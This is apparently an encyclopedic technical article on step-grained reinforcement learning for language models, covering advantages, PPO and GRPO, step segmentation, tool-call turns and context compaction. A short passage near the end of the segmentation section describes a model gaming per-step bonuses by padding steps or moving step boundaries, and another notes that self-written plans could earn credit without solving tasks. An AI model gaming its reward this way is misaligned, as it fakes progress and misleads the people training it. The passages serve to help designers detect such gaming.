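# Step-Grained Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use and Multi-Step Reasoning

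## What step-grained reinforcement learning is

Step-grained reinforcement learning trains large language models by treating each step of a task, such as one tool call or one stage of a calculation, as a single decision. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more probable. The score usually rates the whole attempt, such as whether the answer was right or the code passed its tests, while the parameters determine the probability of each token. Step-grained methods work at the level of steps, between the whole attempt and the single token. Some score every step, using a checking program or a trained process reward model, and others only divide the final score among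 the steps. The name comes from *StepTool* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which presented a method for training tool use.

Interest in the step as a unit has grown as attempts have become longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts a mathematical solution at 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, written in one piece. A model that works with tools may go through 100 turns, where a turn is its complete response before the outside world returns an observation, such as a search result or an error message. In one software-repair setup that the survey cites, attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A single reward at the end of such a long attempt carries very little information about any one early turn.

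### One task, four attempts

For example, suppose a traveller wants to convert a 340-euro fare to dollars and add 12% tax. The model has a calculator and a tool that returns exchange rates. At a rate of 1.10 dollars to the euro, the right answer is 340 × 1.10 × 1.12 = 418.88 dollars. The model makes four attempts, each in three steps: a rate call, a calculator call and a final answer. A checking program gives 1 for the right final answer and 0 for anything else.

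| Attempt | Rate returned | Calculation | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 340 × 1.10 × 1.12 | 418.88 | 1 |
| B | 1.10 | 340 × 1.10 | 374.00 | 0 |
| C | 0.91 | 340 × 0.91 × 1.12 | 346.53 | 0 |
| D | 1.10 | 340 × 1.10 × 1.12 | 418.88 | 1 |

Attempt B leaves out the tax. Attempt C asks for the exchange rate in the wrong direction, from dollars to euros, but does everything else correctly. The reward is an outcome reward, a single score for the finished attempt. This setup is common. For example, *AdaStep* (2026) assumes a reward of 0 at every step before the last, and 1 at the last step only if the attempt succeeds.

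### States, actions and advantages

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma)$. Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The transition function $p$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, $r$ gives the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. For a language model, the state is the text it can condition on when it acts.

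A policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy is the language model itself, with parameters $\theta$. One complete attempt, with all its states, actions and observations, is a trajectory (or rollout), and the return from time $t$ is the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

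Yang and colleagues note that language-model training commonly sets $\gamma$ to 1 because every text ends. With this setting, every step of attempt A has a return of 1, and every step of attempt B has a return of 0.

Under the current policy, the value of a state is the expected return from that state, and the action value is the expected return after taking a particular action there. The advantage is the action value minus the state's value.

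$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a], \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the four attempts match the model's probabilities exactly, so that it fetches the right rate three times in four, always with the same words, and then succeeds two times in three. The value of the opening state is then 1/2. Fetching the right rate raises the chance of success to 2/3, so that call has an advantage of +1/6. Fetching the wrong one lowers the chance to zero, an advantage of −1/2. In attempt B, the first call has an advantage of +1/6, the calculation without tax has an advantage of 0 − 2/3 = −2/3, and the final answer has an advantage of 0 because the outcome is already determined. These add up to −1/2, which is the reward of attempt B minus the value of the opening state. Credit assignment means working out such a division from rewards alone.

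### From the policy gradient to PPO and GRPO

Training needs a rule that turns advantages into changes of the parameters. The policy gradient theorem supplies one, for the expected return $J(\theta)$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The gradient of an action's log-probability is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The size of the advantage scales the update, and its sign determines whether the action becomes more or less likely. The raw return $G_t$ can replace the advantage, as in the early REINFORCE algorithm, and the gradient estimate is still correct on average but very noisy. Subtracting a baseline such as $V(s_t)$ from the return reduces the noise without changing the average.

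Repeated updates on one batch of attempts can wreck a policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed the remedy that became known as PPO. It compares the new policy with the one that produced the attempts, through the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, and maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

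where $\hat{A}_t$ is an estimate of the advantage. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing once it has become 20% more likely than before, and an action with a negative one stops once it has become 20% less likely. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82. Without clipping the average was −0.39, dragged down by one task that went very badly.

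PPO usually takes its advantages from a critic, a second trained model that estimates $V$. The critic's error at one time step is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) sums these errors, giving later ones less weight, $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$. Raising $\lambda$ toward 1 makes the estimate depend less on the critic's predictions and more on the rewards received in the attempt.

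For language models the critic is a burden. It is typically about as large as the model in training, and since the reward normally arrives only at the last token, it is hard to train one that is accurate at every token. On these two grounds *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced it with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and scores each against the rest:

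$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token of attempt $i$ receives this same number, which goes into PPO's clipped objective together with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. With 64 attempts per question, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. The gain was modest by later standards, but it showed that training could work without a critic.

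Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that are almost always solved or almost never solved. If half of 64 attempts succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the advantages. If only one attempt succeeds, the standard deviation is about 0.12, and the advantages are multiplied by about eight. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out and uses $\hat{A}_i = R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)$. It also stops dividing each attempt's contribution by its length, which in GRPO had softened the penalty on long wrong answers.

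### The token, the step and the whole answer

None of these formulas fixes what an "action" is. The same attempt fits the Markov decision process at several grains, and for attempt A, if the model writes 120 tokens in all, they look like this:

| Grain | One action | Decisions in attempt A | What the next state adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | One token | 120 | That token, plus the tool's output whenever a call has just ended |
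| Step | The rate call, the calculation or the final answer | 3 | The complete call and the tool's output |
| Whole answer | Everything the model writes | 1 | Nothing; the attempt is over |

Textbooks usually describe a language model at the token grain. This description is simple for a solution written in one piece, because the next state is the old text plus one token. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that with tools, the state grows one token at a time within a response and then jumps by a whole block of tool output, which makes a token-level critic harder to train.

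At the other extreme, the whole answer is one action. A single-turn task then becomes what *SeeUPO* (2026) calls a contextual bandit, with one situation, one choice and one reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes GRPO in this form, with one probability ratio for the complete output. Yu and colleagues describe classic training on human preferences as the special case of a single step.

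For tool use, there is a good argument for the middle grain, the step. The environment responds only to complete calls, so, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *CAPO*, the agent's decision is the complete action, and tokens are only the units in which the model writes it. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the values that a token-level critic assigned in 2,048 attempts by a search agent. Differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation within an attempt. This suggests that an agent's prospects change mostly from one turn to the next, although the result comes from one training run and the critic's estimates may not match the true values. Mathematical reasoning without tools has no such natural boundary, so researchers have to choose what stretch of text to treat as a step. *Attention as a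 Compass* (2025) uses a coherent segment such as a sentence or a paragraph.

A step-level decision would be of little use if it needed a different kind of model. It does not, because of the chain rule of probability. A step $a_t$ made of $L$ tokens has a probability equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given everything before it, and so its log-probability is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,i} \mid s_t, a_{t,1}, \dots, a_{t,i-1})$$

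Take the correct rate call and pretend that it has only three tokens, with probabilities 0.96, 0.80 and 0.98. The call as a whole then has a probability of 0.75, and its logarithm, −0.284, is the sum of −0.041, −0.223 and −0.020. Gradients of sums are sums of gradients, so the policy gradient for a step is its advantage times the summed token gradients:

$$A(s_t, a_t) \sum_{i=1}^{L} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,i} \mid s_t, a_{t,1}, \dots, a_{t,i-1})$$

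Yu and colleagues train their tool-using models this way. In practice, a programmer copies the step's advantage onto each of its tokens and runs ordinary token-level training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives code that does this with turns. The text also includes the tool's output, which the model did not write, so the code masks those tokens out of the loss. The programmer can also choose where each step begins and ends. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the chain rule to split one output into any number of segments, treating each as an action and the text before it as the state.

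Ren and colleagues prove that the token and turn descriptions of a task give the same return if the rewards and stopping rules are identical and $\gamma$ is 1. Under these conditions, the choice of grain affects the estimates used in training but not the goal. It affects clipping, for example. If each of 40 tokens becomes 1% more likely, each token's ratio is 1.01, which is within PPO's usual limits, but the ratio for the whole step is $1.01^{40}$, or about 1.49, which is far outside them.

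### Options, an older theory of long actions

Reinforcement learning had a theory of actions that last several time steps well before it was applied to language models. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined an option by a policy to follow while it runs, a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state, and an initiation set of states in which it may start. In one of their examples, opening a door, the policy reaches for the knob and turns it, the option ends when the door is open, and it is available only where there is a door. They proved that an agent that chooses only among options and runs each to its end faces a semi-Markov decision process, a generalization of the Markov decision process in which actions can take varying amounts of time. If an option takes $k$ time steps, the value of the state it leads to is discounted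 by $\gamma^k$.

That last detail is why the grains are equivalent only when $\gamma = 1$. A discount of 0.99 per token shrinks all rewards after a 40-token call to about 67% of their size, while a discount of 0.99 per step shrinks them to 99%, however long the call is.

Sutton and colleagues also tested long actions in a grid of four connected rooms. Planning with single moves spread accurate values outwards from the goal by one cell per round. With options for walking to a doorway, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could never reach it, so the planner needed single moves as well. Long actions speed up planning when they end where the task requires a decision.

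A language model's step loosely fits the definition of an option. Its policy is the model, it can start after any text, and it ends at a closing mark or a paragraph break. *MA-RLHF* (2024) applied the same three-part definition to runs of tokens. In its tests, blocks of a fixed number of tokens worked best, though these are very unlike a typical option such as opening a door. Classical semi-Markov methods also treat an option as an indivisible unit, whereas a training update to a language model changes the token probabilities within every step it affects.

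### The penalty on a correct call

The four attempts at the fare have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. Without division by the standard deviation, GRPO gives them advantages of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. (With the division, they are +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the problem is the same.) Every token of attempt B gets −0.5, including the tokens of its first call, which fetched the right rate. The update therefore pushes the model away from that call, even though the call's advantage, by the definition above, is +1/6. The total of −0.5 is right for the attempt as a whole, but GRPO assigns all of it to each step when it should divide it among the steps.

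This does less harm than it first appears to, because the same correct call also occurs in attempts A and D, where it gets +0.5 each time. Its total over the group is +0.5, and the wrong call in attempt C gets −0.5. Averaged over the four attempts, these are +1/8 and −1/8, which match the true advantages weighted by how often the model makes each call: 3/4 × 1/6 = +1/8 and 1/4 × −1/2 = −1/8. GRPO's credit is therefore correct on average, though it can be wrong for an individual call, which partly explains why such a crude rule works.

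But the penalty on a sound call cancels out only if other attempts made the same call in the same situation and succeeded. This condition is easily met at the start of a short task. By turn 40 of a long one, the attempts in a group have diverged, and a sound call may occur only once in the group. If that attempt later fails for an unrelated reason, no successful attempt offsets the penalty on the call.

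## Choosing what counts as one step

Training software must identify where a call begins and ends before it can credit a correct call separately. The choice of step boundaries changes the credit even when the rewards stay the same. In attempt B, the correct rate call has an advantage of +1/6 and the calculation without tax has −2/3 if they count as two steps. If they count as one step, they share an advantage of −1/2.

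Smaller steps separate good decisions from bad ones, but the effect of each step is harder to measure. Suppose the software estimates the value at each boundary by having the model finish the task nine times from that point and taking the fraction of runs that succeed. The correct rate call raises the value from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of about 0.17, but the estimate of that gain has a standard error of about 0.23. Splitting the call into two steps would divide the gain between them and leave each estimate about as noisy.

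### Lines, phrases and fixed lengths

Reasoning without tools has no obvious boundaries between steps, because the model gets no outside response until it gives its final answer. *TRACES* (2026), a method for stopping long reasoning early, reviews the ways of dividing reasoning into steps and finds no agreement on what a step is.

The easiest way to divide a solution into steps is by its layout. A program can split the text at line breaks or blank lines without access to the model's probabilities, and the pieces are usually long enough for a person to read and grade. Single sentences suit mathematics less well because one inference often takes several of them, and single tokens are worse still. *ETR* (2026), a method for shortening reasoning, tracks entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy was a useful training signal when averaged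 over steps separated by blank lines. When measured token by token, it mostly reflected the choice of words, and training on it removed steps that the solution needed.

Rules that split solutions into steps by layout work better for some models than others, because models format their work differently. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) applied the same blank-line rule to four models and had to exclude between 0% and 14% of their solutions, depending on the model. Of 14 excluded solutions in one sample, 13 had fewer than two blank-line units, but splitting at single line breaks would have given all 14 at least two. In training, a solution with only one step gets whole-answer credit, even if the method is described as step-level.

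Certain phrases can also mark a boundary. *ATTNPO* (2026) starts a new step at words such as "First" or "Therefore", but only after a blank line, to avoid cutting too often. It exempts "Wait" and similar words from the blank-line rule because they often introduce redundant checking, which it keeps separate. Such lists need maintenance because another model may use different words when revising its reasoning. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids them by ending each step at the first line break after a token budget is used up. The budget grows if a solution would exceed the maximum number of steps. This limits the computation needed for scoring, but a budget can run out in the middle of an argument.

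### Cutting where the model is uncertain

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, placed boundaries according to where the solution could have gone another way. They called a token a cutpoint if the model had given it a probability below 0.9. For a fixed number of segments $K$, with $c_k$ cutpoints in segment $k$, they chose the boundaries that solve

$$\min \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k^2$$

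Squaring the number of cutpoints in each segment penalises crowded segments, so the best division gives each segment the same number. With ten cutpoints and two segments, the squares add up to 50 if each segment has five cutpoints, and to 82 if one has nine and the other has one. In the main experiment, a segment ended after every five cutpoints.

The text between cutpoints is nearly predetermined, so the chance of success changes little there and measuring it again wastes samples. In one example, the model should have multiplied 24 maple trees by $300 but wrote 600 × 300, and the digit 6 was a cutpoint. The rule chooses boundaries using only probabilities, and one boundary in the same example falls between "she will" and "sell", so boundaries don't always mark a change of subproblem, although Zhang's survey describes them that way.

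For each segment, Guo and colleagues subtracted the value at the start from the value at the end, estimating both from nine sampled completions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% with this method and 45.7% with GRPO. Token-level PPO scored at least 6 points lower than this method.

Segments account for only part of the 11-point gap over GRPO. The method also restricted each update to the cutpoint tokens, and this restriction alone raised GRPO to 53.6%. Segments added 3.1 points when both methods used the restriction and 9.3 points when neither did.

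Ending a segment after every two cutpoints worked slightly better than after every five, and ending it after every 100 worked much worse. The cutpoint rule also beat line breaks and fixed-length segments on GSM8K, while using the smallest sampling budget of the three. On harder problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, the cutpoint rule only matched VinePPO, an earlier method that cuts at line breaks, though it needed far fewer segments.

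Guo and colleagues cut long solutions every 600 tokens, reasoning that a piece of that length almost always contains some uncertain tokens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with a context window of up to 4,000 tokens. When tested with a 2,000-token window, it scored 73.6%, against 62.0% for GRPO. With a 32,000-token window, the scores were 84.8% and 84.0%, so most of the benefit came from reaching the answer sooner.

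Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, made the segment the unit of the whole algorithm, known as SAPO. Its critic estimates values only at segment boundaries, and all tokens in a segment share one advantage and one probability ratio. The boundaries come from entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)$$

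The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A segment ends at each of the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy and at the end of the solution. High entropy and low probability usually go together, but a model that gives one token a probability of 95% can still sample another, which produces an improbable token at a point of low entropy.

In support of the rule, Gao and colleagues found that large jumps in the critic's values were more common at high-entropy tokens. They call the resulting segments coherent reasoning steps, but if three tokens in ten end a segment, the average segment has only 3.3 tokens. Attempt A's 120 tokens would make about 36 segments in a task with three decisions, so SAPO is much closer to token-level training than its description suggests.

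They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on geometry problems with diagrams and tried four ways of cutting. These are the accuracies, in percent, on the geometry test (Geo3K) and two other visual reasoning tests:

| Training | Geo3K | LogicVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 39.2 | 30.6 |
| PPO, by token | 42.6 | 42.7 | 39.7 |
| GRPO, by whole answer | 51.6 | 45.9 | 44.8 |
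| SAPO, cut at line breaks | 41.6 | 46.1 | 42.1 |
| SAPO, cut at prompted "Step 1", "Step 2" | 41.6 | 48.1 | 42.8 |
| SAPO, cut by low probability | 44.4 | 45.0 | 41.6 |
| SAPO, cut by entropy | 52.8 | 47.3 | 45.8 |

The ten-point margin over PPO on Geo3K is a poor measure of what segments add, because PPO learned nothing there. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it ended more than 5 points below the untrained model. PPO also ran with $\lambda = 0.95$, against 0.99 for SAPO. At 0.95, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later has a weight of only about 0.6% in the advantage estimate, so the estimates for early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic. The comparison with GRPO is more informative. The entropy rule beat GRPO by 1.0 to 1.4 points, while the other three rules all scored below GRPO on both Geo3K and MathVerse. The 30% setting also scored best on the Geo3K test questions, which may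 inflate the Geo3K result.

Several other methods adjust these rules. *SHAPE* (2026) keeps the scheme of Guo and colleagues but uses entropy instead of low probability. *PRPO* (2026) cuts at the highest entropy peaks and requires a minimum distance between them, which prevents three-token segments. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) object that a model may hesitate between synonyms that lead to the same argument. According to *TRACES*, cutting by entropy also often separates equations that belong together. *RREDCoT* splits at line breaks first, then repeatedly merges the neighbouring pieces with the lowest combined entropy until a chosen number remain. This looks like a sensible compromise, since it cuts only at existing line breaks and keeps those where the model had a real choice.

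### Turns and tool calls

When a model uses tools, the environment marks where one step ends and the next begins. After the model completes a response, the harness (the software around the model) runs the tool call and returns an observation. The model then chooses its next response using information it could not have had before. For this reason, Zhang treats unaided reasoning as a series of token decisions, and tool use as a series of turns in an environment that the model can only partly observe.

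Treating each turn as one step also has practical advantages. The harness already records where each turn starts and ends, so the boundary does not depend on paragraph breaks or a threshold, and it is defined the same way for every model. This choice also fits Ren and colleagues' finding that a critic's values varied mostly between turns.

The drawback of treating a turn as one step is that a turn can hold thousands of tokens of reasoning, and credit for the whole turn does not show which part of it mattered. In attempt B, the model might have reasoned correctly that the fare needs 12% tax and then left the tax out of the calculator call. A single penalty for that turn would discourage both the correct reasoning and the faulty call. Zhang therefore describes credit for agents as two nested problems, finding the turn that mattered and then finding the tokens that mattered within it.

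The three main domains differ in how much the environment contributes. The function-calling row below follows *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Yang, Long and Chang, 2026).

| Domain | Step | State | Transition | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A line, paragraph or segment | The problem and the solution so far | The new text joins the old | The final answer; for one step, the success rate of completions from that point |
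| Coding with tools | A turn that reads, edits or runs something | The request, the history and the files, only some of which the model has seen | The harness runs the command, files may change, and output returns | Compilation, error codes and tests |
| Function calling | A turn with one or more calls | The request, the available tools, and past calls and observations | The tools run and their results join the history | Valid format, and the right tool, parameter names and values |

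For the purpose of choosing steps, writing a whole program without running any code is like solving a mathematics problem, because no observation arrives until the tests at the end. Once the model can run its own code, each turn can count as one step.

A single tool call is a smaller candidate for a step. It is the easiest unit to check because a parser can find it by its opening and closing marks, and a program can compare its name and arguments with a reference. The reasoning before the call lies outside those marks, so the designer has to decide whether it shares the call's credit. It usually should, because the model chooses the arguments while reasoning. If the reasoning shares the credit and each response contains only one call, the call and the turn are the same step.

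### Several calls in one response

Models now often make several calls at once. *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on realistic product tasks, recorded averages of 1.80 calls per turn for Seed-2.1-Pro and 2.06 for Grok-4.5, and at least four for some other models. Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, write such a turn as one piece of reasoning, a set of $m$ calls and a set of $m$ observations:

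$$\big(R_t,\ \{A_t^{(1)}, \dots, A_t^{(m)}\},\ \{O_t^{(1)}, \dots, O_t^{(m)}\}\big)$$

One paper tested a web-research agent instructed to make three tool calls per turn. With a limit of 100 turns per task, the agent needed an average of 23.8 turns, compared with 45.7 when it made one call per turn. Its accuracy on 100 questions was 68% with three calls per turn and 66% with one. The paper uses "step", "iteration" and "turn" as synonyms, so one of its steps may contain three tool calls where another paper's step contains one.

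Suppose the traveller also wants the fare in pounds. The two exchange rates do not depend on each other, so the model can request both in one response, but the calculation has to wait because it needs the rates. If the model requests the dollar rate correctly and the pound rate in the wrong direction, turn-level credit gives both calls the same credit. But treating the calls as two full steps would misdescribe the task, because the model writes the second call before seeing the result of the first, and the environment changes once, after both.

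The two ideas are compatible, because the turn can remain the unit for states and transitions while a program checks each call separately and the tokens of each call carry their own advantage. The model has to write the calls in some order even when the order is irrelevant, and it may learn that order as if it mattered. To prevent this, *SimpleTool* (2026), whose model produces one call at a time, converts a response with $K$ calls into $K$ training examples and shuffles the earlier calls in each.

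The choice of unit can also change what a model does. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe an experimental 30-billion-parameter model from the Indian company Gnani.AI, which did not release it. Part of its reinforcement learning took place in an environment where an observation followed every call. The team tested it before and after on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard:

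| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel calls | 69.5 | 0.5 |
| Parallel calls to different functions | 80.0 | 0.5 |
| Single Python call | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Multi-turn tasks | 34.0 | 58.0 |
| Overall | 53.8 | 51.2 |

The model improved at single calls and multi-turn work but almost stopped making parallel calls, so its overall score fell slightly. In 95 of the 96 cases the team examined, it made the missing call one turn later. The benchmark required both calls in the same message, so the delay counted as a failure. A user would wait an extra turn and usually still get a correct result.

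Raj and colleagues attribute the habit to the environment. This is plausible, but the run also introduced a language reward, a repetition penalty and a new mixture of tasks, and no matching run allowed several calls per turn. The 95 cases show that the model kept the ability, but they don't prove what changed the habit. A model that will work in a harness with parallel calls should still have them available in training, where a designer can check whether it uses them.

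### Subgoals that span several turns

The effects of some decisions appear only several turns later. An agent with access to thousands of tools must decide when it has found enough of them, and it may not discover a mistake until it tries to use them. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores such work by phase. The model searches for tools in an exploration phase and uses them in an execution phase. It begins each phase by writing a plan, and the type of plan identifies the phase.

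In an execution plan, the model names the tools it will use, lists the dependencies between the calls, and sorts the calls into layers. The first layer contains every call that needs no other call's result, the second contains those that need only results from the first, and so on. All calls in a layer can run at the same time. In the fare example, the two rate calls would form one layer and the calculations the next. The phase score depends on whether the search returned the planned tools, whether the dependencies match a reference graph of 50,011 tools, whether the order of the layers is valid in that graph, and whether the calls follow the plan.

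Since the model writes these plans itself, it could earn credit for tidy plans that do not solve the task. Yue and colleagues therefore multiply the phase score by the final answer's score, clipped to between 0 and 1, so a failed attempt gets no credit for its phases. This prevents the problem effectively, but it also denies credit to a good phase in an attempt that fails later, and providing that credit is much of the purpose of step rewards. The method also averages the phase scores over the attempt and adds the average to an advantage shared by all of the attempt's tokens, so the update does not distinguish between phases.

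Subgoals also have to fit the available tools. Yang, Long and Chang train one model, the planner, to divide a request into subtasks and another, the executor, to carry them out. A subtask can be too coarse to match any tool, such as "work out the price of the trip", or too fine, such as "find the currency code for the euro" when the exchange-rate tool does this itself. To address this, they train the two models together and reward the planner for what the executor achieves. Each subtask names a single tool call, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about subgoals that take many turns.

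### A procedure for choosing the unit

For a new task, this order of decisions avoids most of the problems above:

1. Establish when the environment responds. If tools return observations, start with the turn.
2. Look inside a sample of turns. Where one contains several calls, keep it as the unit for states and transitions but check each call separately. Where it contains long reasoning, consider dividing the reasoning as well.
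3. For reasoning without tools, start with line breaks and count the steps per solution for the model that will be trained. If many solutions have only one or two, try a token budget or cut by uncertainty.
4. Take a few dozen attempts and let the model complete each one many times from every proposed boundary. Merge neighbouring steps when the success rate hardly changes between them, and divide a step when it changes sharply inside.
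5. Train with whole-answer credit too, on the same budget. Three of the four segmentations in the SAPO experiment would have failed this test on Geo3K.

A step is too short if nobody can judge it without reading what comes next. The fragment "340 ×" from the fare calculation is neither right nor wrong, so a model scoring it will rely on superficial features. When advantages are estimated by repeated sampling, steps that are too short produce many consecutive advantages smaller than their standard errors.

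Graders disagree about a step that mixes a good and a bad decision. If a step uses the correct exchange rate but then leaves out the tax, one grader approves it because of the rate and another rejects it because of the tax. Completions sampled from the middle of such a step also succeed much more often than completions sampled from its end. Splitting the step where the success rate falls separates the two decisions.

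The third fault appears only during training. If the number of steps per attempt keeps rising while the success rate stays flat, the model has probably learned to gain reward by moving the step boundaries. With a bonus of 0.1 for every valid step, fetching the same exchange rate three times earns more than fetching it once, and a model that writes its own "Step 1" and "Step 2" headings can pad a solution even more easily. Boundaries set by the harness are harder to manipulate than headings, but a model can still add turns, so the total reward should not grow with the number of steps.

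## Defining the state, the transition and the end of an episode

The model makes every step with particular information in front of it, and training has to reproduce that information exactly. In the simplest design, the information is the full history. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, use this design under the name "language decision process", in which the state is

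$$s_t = (P, h_t), \qquad h_t = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

Here $P$ is the task prompt and $h_t$ holds the earlier steps and observations. The transition only appends text, so $h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$. In attempt A, the state before the calculation consists of the traveller's request, the tool descriptions, the rate call and the returned rate of 1.10. For a mathematical solution written without tools, the text so far is the true state, because nothing outside it affects what happens next.

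### What the history leaves out

Tools connect the model to things that appear only partly in the text. The exchange-rate service stores a whole table of rates, and the model receives one of them. A repository may hold thousands of files when the model has opened five, and a web page can change between visits. Such a task is partially observable, meaning that the environment has a hidden state and each observation gives some information about it. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof et al., 2026) describes phone control, tool calling and coding as partially observable tasks with a single reward at the end of each attempt.

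The hidden part of the state can decide the outcome. Suppose a coding model runs tests that sometimes leave a cache file, and this file will break the next build. If the test output is the same either way, two attempts can have identical histories but different chances of success. The model can't distinguish them, and the value of their shared history is an average over both cases. In the attempt with the file, training may penalize sound steps for a failure the file caused.

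Although its length is a drawback, the full history is still the most informative state that can be built from the observations, since summarizing it can only lose information.

The harness also has a hidden state, such as a turn counter or a rule for shortening the history. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a training framework from Microsoft, therefore defines the hidden state as the pair of harness state and environment state. The model receives only the prompt that the harness builds from them. Ríos-García and colleagues instead count the harness as part of the policy. Both descriptions fit the same software, but putting the harness in the environment is more convenient for training, because an update changes the model's parameters but not the harness.

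### When the harness rewrites the history

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer MiniMax, places everything outside the model's own text generation in the environment. The state is the current content of the context window, the text that the model can process at one time. An action is one complete model call, which may contain reasoning, a tool call, a message to another agent, an instruction to manage the context, or several of these together. The next state is

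$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{trans}}(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

where the function $f_{\text{trans}}$ may append text, cut the history or rewrite it completely. MiniMax trains on each pair $(s_t, a_t)$ as a separate sample, so the model does not need to know how the state arose. If the harness is a program that the trainer cannot inspect, a gateway between the two records each prompt and response. MiniMax calls this a Markov decision process. That is a loose use of the term, since files and web pages outside the window still affect what happens next. The records are nevertheless correct, because each action is paired with the text that the model actually had.

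In MiniMax's own search tests, the harness drops all of the model's replies and tool results when the text passes 30% of the maximum context. This transition returns the episode practically to its opening state, even though the agent may have been searching for a long time.

More often, the harness compacts the history by replacing old turns with a summary. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), this usually happens when the context is 90% to 95% full, and the model usually writes the summary itself. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that the summary is the agent's only record of the removed turns, and that the next summary builds on it. A detail that one summary omits is therefore lost unless the agent can find it again in the environment.

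Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained coding models under these conditions in *CompactionRL*. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of context remain, the harness prompts the model to write a summary. The next state contains the system prompt, the summary and normally the last two turns. The user's original request is not on this list, so it survives only if the summary repeats it. In the fare task, a summary such as "convert 340 euros to dollars at 1.10" would omit the 12% tax. The model would then calculate 374.00, the same wrong answer as in attempt B, but the error would be in the summary, since the calculation would follow correctly from the state.

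A summary is an action if the model being trained writes it, and part of the environment if a separate model or a fixed rule shortens the history. Li and colleagues train on the tokens of the model's own summaries and give each summary the same final reward as the other steps, though *RECAP* (2026) argues that this reward is a noisy signal about any single summary.

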